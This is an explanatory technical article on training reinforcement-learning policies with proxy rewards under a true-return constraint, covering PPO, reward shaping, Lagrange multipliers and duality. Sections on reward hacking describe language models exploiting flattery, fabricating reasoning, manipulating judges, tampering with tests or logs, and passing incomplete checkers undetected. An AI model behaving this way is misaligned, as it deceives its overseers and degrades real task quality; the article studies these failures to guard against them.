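# Constraining a policy trained on a proxy reward to do as well on the true objective: the Lagrangian approach

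## What is a proxy reward, and why is a fixed weight on it unreliable?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a number it receives after each action. In the simplest case, the reward measures exactly what the designers want, such as 1 when a chess program wins or 1 when a household robot puts a mug in the sink. Such rewards are often too infrequent, or too expensive to measure, for an agent to learn much from them. Designers therefore train the agent on a proxy reward, a substitute that is easier to obtain and that they expect to rise when the true reward does. That expectation is sometimes wrong, and an agent that earns a high proxy reward may do the real task badly.

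The usual compromise is to add the two rewards together, with a weight on the proxy. Because that weight is hard to choose, some researchers instead let the agent collect proxy reward only if it also reaches a set level on the real task.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s (for a robot, the position and speed of every joint), a set of actions a, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in every state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training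 changes its parameters.

Designers will judge the policy by its expected discounted return, the true objective:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E stands for the average over many runs of the policy. Other names for J are the task return and the extrinsic return.

The same framework applies to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt and the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, and γ is commonly 1 because every response ends.

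J is a single number for a whole policy, but improving the policy requires knowing which actions helped. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose in that state. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If turning left has an expected return of 7, turning right has an expected return of 3, and the policy does each half the time, then V is 5 and the advantages are +2 and −2.

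### Policy gradients and PPO

Policy-gradient methods use advantages directly to update the policy. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and a second network helps estimate the advantage of each action it took. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. It moves the parameters in the direction of the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) over the sampled steps, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

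The weak point is the size of the step. The data describe the old policy, and if the algorithm squeezes too many updates out of one batch the policy can change so much that the estimates no longer apply to it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simple brake, and their method, PPO, has since become a standard tool in robotics and in the training of language models. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO maximises the average of

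min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take an action with an advantage of +1. Making it 20 per cent more likely lifts this term from 1 to 1.2, and making it 50 per cent more likely still gives 1.2, so there is nothing to gain by going further on the same batch. The cap does not protect mistakes: if an update has made a bad action more likely, the full loss counts, and the gradient pulls the probability back down. After several passes over the batch the agent collects new data with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

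Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39, worse than a random policy.

### Four kinds of proxy

We denote a proxy reward by h(s, a) and its expected discounted return by H(π), which is defined like J but with h in place of r. A task-only policy is trained on r alone, and a proxy-only policy is trained on h alone.

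Four kinds of proxy are common. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that it has seldom visited or cannot yet predict. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that such a bonus typically shrinks as states become familiar. A hand-written heuristic rewards behaviour that the designer believes will help. In the cart-and-pole task in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the environment gives −1 when the pole falls and nothing otherwise, while the heuristic gives 0.1 each time the agent pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole leans. A teacher-agreement reward is for choosing the actions that an expert, or a policy trained earlier, would have chosen. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers fit to comparisons between pairs of outputs, judged by human annotators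 or another AI system, and then use to score new outputs. Yang and colleagues describe this as the most common way of obtaining a reward for language models.

All four give the agent something to learn from long before the true reward does, but they can also steer it away from doing the task well. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for entering a new room in a game even if the room doesn't help it make progress, and a teacher's way of doing the task may not be the best one. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A heuristic that rewards a human-looking gait will help the robot stay upright and move, but may then keep it from finding a faster gait that doesn't look human.

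### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outcomes. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy leads the agent to gain proxy return in ways that lower the true return or fail to raise it. A misspecified proxy can remain harmless for a long time if the agent never reaches the behaviours that the proxy ranks wrongly.

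*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. Its designers want a clean house with everything in its place, but the robot can earn the reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets or pushing them under tables. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this gaming of the reward from cases in which a system breaks the intended limits of its training environment.

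Researchers long treated such cases as curiosities, each with its own bug, but the survey by Wang and colleagues gives them a common explanation. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their account, high proxy reward goes together with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then drives the policy towards outputs unlike anything in the data used to build the proxy, where the score depends on superficial signs of quality. Their "proxy compression hypothesis" gives three causes. First, a single score summarises many things that people care about, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Second, optimisation pushes a capable policy towards the easiest behaviour that earns that score. Third, when developers retrain the scorer alongside the policy, both can end up missing the same flaws.

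Wang and colleagues also sort the hacks by what the policy exploits. The shallowest hacks exploit surface features that raters tend to like, such as length and flattery. Deeper ones fabricate reasoning that ends in the right answer, then manipulate the judge, and the deepest interfere with the tests or logs that would reveal the hacking. They extend the account to verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as unit tests for code. These checks score only the result, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation, though many people assume such rewards are safe.

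The hypothesis is qualitative, so a designer cannot use it to predict how hard a particular proxy can be optimized before it fails. It does make clear that any scheme for trading the true objective J against the proxy H requires someone to be able to measure J. A robot simulator can compute the true reward, although that reward is sparse. In the survey's account of language models, nobody observes the true reward during training. Interference with the tests would also spoil the measurement of J.

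### Three policies and one weight

Suppose that an agent could end up with any of three policies, with the following returns.

| Policy | J (true) | H (proxy) | J + 0.5H | J + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 13 |

B is the best policy. No policy has a higher true return than its 10, and it has more proxy return than A, the only other policy that reaches 10. Maximising J alone does not distinguish A from B, and maximising H alone selects C. Maximising the plain sum J + H also selects C, by 13 to 12, which is a small example of reward hacking because it gives up six units of true return for seven units of proxy return. B gets its two units of proxy return without any loss of true return.

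Now put a fixed weight w on the proxy and maximise J + wH. In PPO this is easy to do: returns add up, so the advantages do too, and the algorithm simply uses the advantage for the true reward plus w times the advantage for the proxy. B scores 10 + 2w and C scores 4 + 9w. B stays ahead as long as

10 + 2w > 4 + 9w, that is, w < 6/7 ≈ 0.857

and it beats A for every w above zero. Any weight between 0 and 6/7 therefore gives the right answer, which sounds like a generous range.

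Nobody knows the range beforehand, because the threshold is the difference in true return between B and C divided by the difference in their proxy returns, and training has not yet produced those policies. The threshold also depends on the units of the proxy. If the designer had made the proxy reward ten times as large for the same behavior, H would be 0, 20 and 90, and the threshold would drop to about 0.086. Adding another policy can change the threshold too. A policy with J = 9.9 and H = 2.5 would score higher than B at any weight above 0.2. Real agents choose among a continuum of policies, and where they can give up a little true return for a little more proxy return, any positive weight may reduce the true return.

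A very small weight is safe when choosing among the policies in the table, but an agent has to find a policy by learning. The designer added the proxy because the true reward was too sparse to learn from. A weight of 0.001 may bring that problem back, leaving the agent with a policy far worse than A, B or C. The weight w should be large enough early in training to guide the agent and small enough by the end not to mislead it, and a single fixed value may not meet both requirements.

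In practice, people choose a weight by training with one, checking the true return, and training again with another, a process that Lee and colleagues call tedious and computationally expensive. A weight that suits one task may not suit the next, because the scales of both rewards change. Schulman and colleagues had a similar problem with the coefficient on a penalty that limits how far each update moves the policy. They write that it is hard to find one coefficient that works across problems, or even throughout a single problem as learning proceeds. Their own results show less sensitivity than this suggests, since fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 all had average scores between 0.62 and 0.72. But that penalty only limits the size of each update, whereas the weight on a proxy changes which policy is optimal. In the three-policy example, raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the true return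 from 10 to 4.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

There is one class of proxy for which the weight cannot do this damage. It came out of a well-known failure. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and paid it for making progress. As Bahrpeyma recounts, the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the payment over and over, and never had to arrive. The next year Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add a reward without creating such a loop. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential on every move:

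F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding these payments up along a run shows why this is safe. Over three steps, with each payment discounted as usual, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, the first term goes to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Tasks that end need one extra condition, usually that the potential of every final state is zero. Otherwise the agent could gain by finishing in one state rather than another.

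Suppose a far state has potential 0, a near state has potential 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving from far to near gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is −9 after one step of discounting, so the round trip's total reward is 0. A naive progress bonus might instead give 9 for each approach and no penalty for each retreat. An agent that moved back and forth forever would then collect a discounted total of about 47, more than the reward for reaching many goals.

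In the three-policy example, any potential-based proxy would have to give A, B and C the same H, since all three start from the same place. Their returns are 0, 2 and 9, so this proxy is not potential-based and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. The same is true of most proxies that people use. Bahrpeyma notes that, under the converse part of the theorem, other forms of shaping can be harmless in particular environments, but only the potential-based form is safe whatever the environment's dynamics and rewards. Forbes and colleagues have since widened the safe class for exploration bonuses. One of their constructions subtracts the whole bonus by the end of the episode. A later one, from 2025, uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus, so that an action that is worse for the true objective still looks worse after the bonus is added. That guarantee assumes that training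 settles on a stable policy.

This kind of safety has a drawback. If the proxy adds the same constant to every policy's score, it cannot favour B over A, so a designer who has a real use for H beyond its guidance loses that use.

Even if shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the agent may not reach it sooner, or at all. The theorem compares policies at the end of perfect optimisation, and real training stops long before that. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two agents that learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values and corrects it after each step. One agent receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but has Φ(s) added to all its starting values for state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections, because the Φ terms that enter one agent's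 updates through the reward enter the other's through its table. They also behave identically under the usual ways of choosing actions, which depend only on differences between the values in a state. Shaping in this setting is therefore equivalent to choosing the starting Q-values, and a bad choice can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, starting values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial when the environment is deterministic.

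With neural networks, practice departs further from the theorem. Adding a constant to the whole potential should make no difference in theory, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well shaping worked. Gupta and colleagues (2022) did prove that certain shaping choices reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that reports of faster convergence come mostly from grid worlds and other small systems, while most successes in robotics have used direct shaping, which lacks the policy-invariance guarantee. Lee and colleagues write that "policy invariance does not imply policy improvement", and they report that methods with the guarantee often do worse than training on the heuristic alone.

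### Weights that change during training

If a fixed weight cannot both guide the agent early and leave it alone later, the weight can change during training. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) changes it on a schedule. It blends a guess about long-term reward into the agent's immediate reward and multiplies γ by a coefficient below 1, which shortens the agent's horizon. The coefficient rises from round to round, so the guess fades and the horizon lengthens. With γ = 0.99 and a coefficient of 0.9, a reward thirty steps away counts for about 3 per cent of its value, against 74 per cent without the coefficient. The schedule continues whether or not the true return is improving. Hu and colleagues instead learn a separate weight for each state and action by solving a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner one trains the policy on the true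 reward plus the weighted heuristic, and the outer one adjusts the weights to raise the resulting policy's true return. They tested this on the cart and pole with a deliberately harmful heuristic, which gave the agent −0.1 whenever the lean got smaller. The learned weights turned negative, and two of the three variants kept the pole up for around 180 steps out of 200 in the version with continuous actions. A single learned weight did better still in that test, but separate weights helped when the heuristic was helpful on one side and harmful on the other. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the bi-level approach needs the inner problem to have either a unique best policy or best policies that all have the same true return. With a single weight on the three policies above, this condition fails at w = 6/7, where B and C tie for best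 but have true returns of 10 and 4. The outer optimisation also has to estimate, from the sparse true reward alone, how changing the weights affects J through the policy's training. It tries to raise J but sets no level that the policy has to reach.

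## How is "at least as good on the true objective" written as a constraint?

Instead of searching for a weight on the proxy, the designer can state the acceptable true return outright. Let b, the reference level, be the true return that the trained policy has to reach. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ b

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the condition, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J + H. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Researchers mostly use these for safety, where the agent maximises its task reward while keeping the number of collisions, for example, below a limit, but here the constraint is on the task reward.

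J is an average over runs, so the constraint doesn't limit how badly a single run can go. A policy that earns 20 on half of its runs and 0 on the others still satisfies J ≥ 10.

Some methods maximise H alone under the same constraint. True return above b then adds nothing to the agent's objective, as it would with J + H. But the proxy's units no longer matter, because multiplying h by ten multiplies every policy's H by ten and leaves the order of the feasible policies unchanged.

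### Where to set the level

The strictest level that any policy can meet is max J, the highest true return attainable. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses this level for exploration bonuses. It writes the constraint as an equality, J(π) − max J = 0, which is equivalent to J(π) ≥ max J because no policy can exceed the maximum. The maximum is unknown during training, so the paper's algorithm, EIPO, uses an approximation.

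Requiring the exact maximum true return leaves very little room to optimize the proxy, so several papers subtract a tolerance. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a set of varied policies for one task, so that a robot can switch to another way of moving if an obstacle or a failed motor prevents the usual one. The proxy rewards each policy for visiting states that distinguish it from the others, and every policy's true return must be within ε of the best. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) also seeks variety but makes the tolerance proportional, setting b = c · max J with c between 0 and 1. The proportional form needs positive returns. With a best return of −100 and c = 0.9, b would be −90, which no policy can reach. An additive tolerance avoids this problem, but the designer has to choose it to suit each task's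 reward scale.

*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the proportional form to make robots move more naturally. Its proxy rewards movement that resembles demonstrations, which often fit the task badly. For example, a humanoid had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones with reference motions recorded on flat ground. When a fixed weight made style half of the total reward, the robot imitated well but failed on both terrains. With the constraint, its task reward stayed close to that of a task-only policy, and it imitated the demonstrations better than any baseline that could do the task. Wen and colleagues warn that overestimating the best return makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, and underestimating it lowers final performance.

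A second option is to compare the policy with one trained without the proxy. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) do this in *TGRL*, where the proxy rewards agreement with a teacher. They argue that an agent should use the teacher only when that beats learning from reward alone, so they train a task-only policy alongside the main one and set b to the task-only policy's current return. This means b changes as the task-only policy learns, and reaches max J if that policy becomes optimal. But if the true reward is so sparse that the task-only policy never finds it, b stays at zero, and in a task with no negative rewards every policy is feasible, including one that hacks the proxy.

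This weakness matters in the 29 robot tasks that Lee and colleagues studied, where task-only policies generally had lower true returns than proxy-only policies. Their algorithm, HEPO, therefore requires the policy to do at least as well as a proxy-only policy. They also tried a task-only policy as the reference, on tasks such as making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet with a robot arm. With that reference, HEPO still beat task-only training, but it did notably worse than with the proxy-only reference, and sometimes worse than the proxy-only policy itself.

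A company that already runs a working policy can use that policy's return as the required level. Research on conservative exploration also uses a baseline policy, but it constrains the agent throughout learning. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires the agent's total reward to be, at every moment, at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned by then. Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and the fraction is 90 per cent. An agent that follows the baseline for nine episodes has 90, which is also the requirement after ten, so it can earn nothing in the tenth. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) rules this out by requiring the expected reward of every episode to stay close to the baseline's. A constrained Markov decision process is less strict than either. As *Conservative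 Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out, it restricts the optimal policy and not the learning algorithm. This suits an exploration bonus, which may cause the agent to score badly for a while.

*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) uses the agent's own previous return as the reference, rather than another policy, and sets b to that return multiplied by a factor slightly greater than 1. While the return is zero, b is zero too, and the agent is free to explore. Once the agent earns some reward, b starts to rise. An agent that has stopped improving can then never satisfy the constraint, because b is always above its last return. In this method a lasting violation shrinks the weight on the proxy towards zero, so the constraint ends up fading out the proxy, starting from the agent's first success.

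The choice of level can change which policy wins. The table below applies five levels to the three example policies, A (J = 10, H = 0), B (J = 10, H = 2) and C (J = 4, H = 9), and to a fourth, D (J = 9.9, H = 2.5).

| Reference level | b | Feasible policies | Highest J + H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable J | 10 | A, B | B (12) |
| Best attainable J, less a tolerance of 0.5 | 9.5 | A, B, D | D (12.4) |
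| Deployed baseline that earns 7 | 7 | A, B, D | D (12.4) |
| Exactly optimised proxy-only policy | 4 | A, B, C, D | C (13) |
| Task-only policy that has learned nothing | 0 | A, B, C, D | C (13) |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the policy can lose at most 0.5 of true return, however high its proxy reward. D loses 0.1, which is within this limit. Using a fixed weight instead doesn't set a limit in advance.

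### At the maximum, the proxy only breaks ties

When b equals max J, the problem simplifies to maximising H among the feasible policies. No policy can have a J above the maximum, and the constraint excludes every policy below it, so all feasible policies have the same J, and maximising J + H among them is the same as maximising H. This follows from the definitions rather than from a result in Chen and colleagues' paper.

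The solution is a lexicographic optimum. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a policy that maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second. In the example, A and B tie at J = 10, and B is the optimum because its proxy return is higher.

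The weight on the proxy no longer matters either. With b = 10, maximising J + wH selects B whether w is 0.001 or 1,000, so the designer doesn't need to find the safe range below 6/7. But when a single policy maximises J, the proxy has no effect on the choice. The constraint also excludes D, which has 25 per cent more proxy return than B for 1 per cent less true return. A designer who values the proxy for its own sake, as Wen and colleagues value a natural gait, may well prefer D.

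Skalse and colleagues stress that lexicographic optimisation generally leads to different policies from a constraint with a fixed threshold. In the table, for example, a threshold of 7 selects D, while the lexicographic optimum is B. The two coincide when the threshold is exactly the maximum. They say one advantage of the lexicographic form is that the designer doesn't need to know beforehand what level is attainable. Their policy-gradient algorithm allows a small tolerance below the best value it has found, because its Lagrangian method relies on strict feasibility, meaning that some policy must exceed the required level, and no policy exceeds the maximum.

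### With exact optimisation, the proxy-only level changes nothing

Lee and colleagues' level has the opposite property: if the reference policy is exactly optimal for the proxy, the constraint never excludes the policy that would have won without it. This derivation also uses only the definitions and does not come from their paper. Let π_H be a policy that maximises H, and let π_M be a policy that maximises J + H without any constraint. Since π_M has the highest sum,

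J(π_M) + H(π_M) ≥ J(π_H) + H(π_H)

and since π_H has the highest proxy return,

H(π_H) ≥ H(π_M)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the H terms, which appear on both sides, leaves

J(π_M) ≥ J(π_H)

So π_M already satisfies the constraint, and the constrained problem has the same solution as maximizing J + H without the constraint. In the example, the proxy-only policy is C, so b = 4. C also has the highest J + H and satisfies the constraint, so the agent gets a true return of 4 when it could have had 10. Changing the weight on the proxy doesn't help, because the same proof works for J + wH with any positive w.

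The constraint can therefore affect the result only while training falls short of the optimum, as it nearly always does with neural networks. Lee and colleagues' results suggest such a shortfall, since policies trained on J + H had slightly lower true returns than policies trained on H alone, which the last inequality rules out for exact optimisers. In such conditions, the proxy-only policy sometimes learns the task faster, and the constraint can help by keeping the main policy from falling behind it. A better optimiser, however, would not turn C into B.

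With exact optimisation, the task-only level would also be the highest, because a perfectly trained task-only policy attains max J. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the order was usually reversed. Which reference is stricter therefore depends on how hard it is to learn from the true reward, and a designer who can train both policies could set b to the higher of their returns.

### Why keep a proxy that the final policy barely uses?

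Even if the strictest constraint reduces the proxy to a tie-breaker, training with the proxy may still work better than training on J alone. The constraint specifies which policy training should end with, but the agent still has to find that policy, and the proxy may help it do so.

A sparse true reward can be of little help in that search. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing a line ten metres away and nothing before that. If an untrained robot never gets that far, every run has a return of 0, so PPO's advantage estimates carry no information about which actions were better. Putting more weight on J doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. Zheng and colleagues report that PPO with only the true reward failed on all five of their tasks. When they added both a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions and speeds and their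 moving constraint, the agent consistently solved the three robot tasks and reached success rates of 0.8 in a small maze and 1 on a pendulum. Adding the bonus without the constraint worked less well, which they attribute to the agent being more distracted by the bonus after it first reaches the target.

The proxy can also help after the agent has found the true reward. Lee and colleagues note that a sparse or delayed reward gives noisy estimates of how good a policy is. If a robot arm makes hundreds of small movements and then receives a single reward of 1 for opening a cabinet, that reward barely indicates which movements mattered. A heuristic reward for moving the hand closer to the handle gives feedback on each movement.

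Both benefits depend on the proxy being active while the policy is still bad. Kumar and colleagues enforce their constraint with a switch that adds the diversity reward only when the policy's return is within ε of the best. That makes sense for a proxy meant to vary policies that already work. An exploration bonus behind the same switch would be off while the policy's return was low, which is when the agent needs to explore.

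### The constraint protects whatever J measures

J is the true objective because the designer chose it as such. For running robots, Lee and colleagues define the task reward as progress towards a destination. The heuristic for their four-legged robot also includes penalties for using energy and for pushing joints to their limits. An owner might care about both, but the constraint covers only progress, so a policy can satisfy it no matter how much energy it uses or wear it causes.

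The same problem arises when J comes from an automatic checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models trained on such checks and gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. Such code earns the same reward as correct code. Suppose one policy writes correct code for 60 per cent of problems and wrong code that passes for another 10 per cent, while the figures for a second policy are 45 and 30 per cent. If J is the pass rate, the policies score 0.70 and 0.75. With a reference level of 0.72, the constraint would reject the better policy and accept the worse one.

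More detailed logging would not reveal that the checker accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and they compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. They prove that the complete training record, including every response, reward and gradient, has the same probability distribution in both, so no monitor that sees only this record can distinguish the two. They also prove that no correction computed from the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of correct answers. A constraint whose J comes from the same checker adds no information to the record, so the result applies to it too. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the findings to correct the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted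 errors and raised the share of correct answers.

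## When does a Lagrange multiplier solve the constrained problem?

Algorithms such as PPO maximise the return of a single reward and cannot handle a separate condition like J(π) ≥ b. The usual remedy is to move the condition into the reward, by adding a term that is positive when the policy exceeds the level and negative when it falls short:

L(π, α) = J(π) + H(π) + α( J(π) − b )

This is the Lagrangian, and α ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. With α = 2, a policy that falls short of the level by one unit of true return loses two units of score.

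For a fixed α, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning. J and H are discounted sums over the same steps, so L is the expected discounted return of the reward

(1 + α) r(s, a) + h(s, a)

minus αb, which is the same for every policy. Chen and colleagues write their objective in this form. Dividing the reward by 1 + α shows that the agent is maximising J + wH with w = 1/(1 + α). A multiplier of 0 therefore means a weight of 1 on the proxy, a multiplier of 1 means a weight of 1/2, and a very large multiplier means a weight near zero. At any given α the agent learns just what it would have learned with the corresponding fixed weight. The difference is that the designer chooses b and an algorithm searches for α.

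### Every multiplier gives an upper bound

Let P* be the highest J + H that any feasible policy achieves, and let d(α) be the highest value of L(π, α) over all policies, feasible or not. The function d is the dual function. For a feasible policy J − b is at least zero, so its Lagrangian is at least its J + H. This applies to the best feasible policy too, and hence

d(α) ≥ P* for every α ≥ 0

This inequality is weak duality, and it holds without any assumptions about the problem. The lowest value of d is the tightest such bound. If it equals P*, the duality gap is zero and strong duality holds.

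For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in α with value J + H at α = 0 and slope J − b. The dual function is the maximum of these lines at each α, so it is convex, and its slope at α is J(π) − b for the policy π that maximises L there. An algorithm can therefore choose which way to move α by measuring the policy's true return. If that return is below b, the slope is negative and increasing α tightens the bound. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that J − b can still be used as the slope when training only nearly maximises L, with an error no larger than the amount by which L falls short of its maximum.

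For the example policies A (J = 10, H = 0), B (J = 10, H = 2) and C (J = 4, H = 9) with b = 7, the lines are 10 + 3α, 12 + 3α and 13 − 3α, respectively. A's line is always two units below B's, so d(α) = max(12 + 3α, 13 − 3α).

| α | L for B | L for C | d(α) | Slope, J − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 | 13 | −3 (C is best) |
| 1/12 | 12.25 | 12.75 | 12.75 | −3 (C is best) |
| 1/6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −3 or +3 (tie) |
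| 1/2 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 | +3 (B is best) |

The minimum is 12.5, at α = 1/6. But the best feasible policy of the three is B, with J + H = 12, which leaves a gap of 0.5. The gap disappears if the agent can toss a coin before each run and follow B on heads and C on tails. Its average true return is then 7, which exactly meets the required level, and its average proxy return is 5.5, for a total of 12.5.

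### Why mixtures close the gap

A policy has no memory of a coin toss, so it isn't obvious that the mixture of B and C is a policy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't generally average their returns. Suppose a door has two locks, the agent can turn the key or walk away at each, and opening both earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that always turns the key has J = 1 and one that never does has J = 0. An agent that turns the key half the time at each lock opens the door on a quarter of its runs, so its J is 0.25 rather than the average of 0.5.

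J is not concave in the action probabilities, so the usual theorems about convex optimisation do not apply. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) construct a small decision process in which the set of feasible policies is also not convex.

The difficulty goes away if one describes a policy by how often it does things. Its occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action a there:

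μ(s, a) = Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

The true return is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the proxy return is the same sum with h in place of r. Both are linear in μ, so averaging two occupancy measures averages their returns.

An occupancy measure also determines an ordinary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. Tossing a coin to choose between the two agents at the door gives an occupancy of 0.5 for turning each key. The agent reaches the first lock on every run, so it turns the first key with probability 0.5. It reaches the second lock on only half its runs, so it turns the second key with probability 0.5/0.5 = 1. This policy needs no memory, and it opens the door half the time, as the coin toss did.

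Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. No entry can be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the transition probability, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. These conditions are linear too. With finitely many states and actions, they define a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this standard fact to rewrite a constrained problem as a linear program. A linear program has no duality gap if it has a feasible point and a finite optimum.

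### The zero-gap theorem

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so their occupancy measures don't form a polytope. Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero in this case if rewards are bounded, the agent may use any policy, and some policy satisfies J(π) > b (strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition).

The proof first shows that the best attainable J + H is a concave function of the required true return. For any two required levels, an equal mixture of the occupancy measures of their best policies has a true return at least halfway between the levels and a J + H exactly halfway between the two best values. The best value at the halfway level is therefore at least the average of the other two, and the same argument for unequal mixtures establishes concavity. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem from convex analysis, concavity and strict feasibility then imply a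 zero gap.

With mixtures allowed, the best J + H in the example is 13 for any level up to 4, then falls in a straight line to 12 at a level of 10. Without mixtures, it drops to 12 as soon as the level passes 4 and stays there. The gap of 0.5 at b = 7 arose because this step function is not concave.

The line falls by 1/6 for each unit of level, and 1/6 is also the optimal multiplier. Ding and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal multiplier is a slope of the best value at the required level, with the sign reversed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes multipliers as prices on constraints. At b = 7, requiring one more unit of true return reduces J + H by 1/6 of a unit.

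The argument depends on J and H being expected sums under one fixed set of transition probabilities. It still holds under some changes to the reward. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the theorem to a class of risk measures by fixing an auxiliary threshold, which makes the risk-adjusted return an expected sum of bounded rewards again. The argument fails when a designer wants a guarantee for the worst case over a range of possible transition probabilities, such as J ≥ b on every robot in a fleet with differing wear. Each policy can have a different worst case, so worst-case returns don't average as ordinary returns do. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with only two states and two actions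 in which the duality gap is strictly positive.

### The right multiplier can still give the wrong policy

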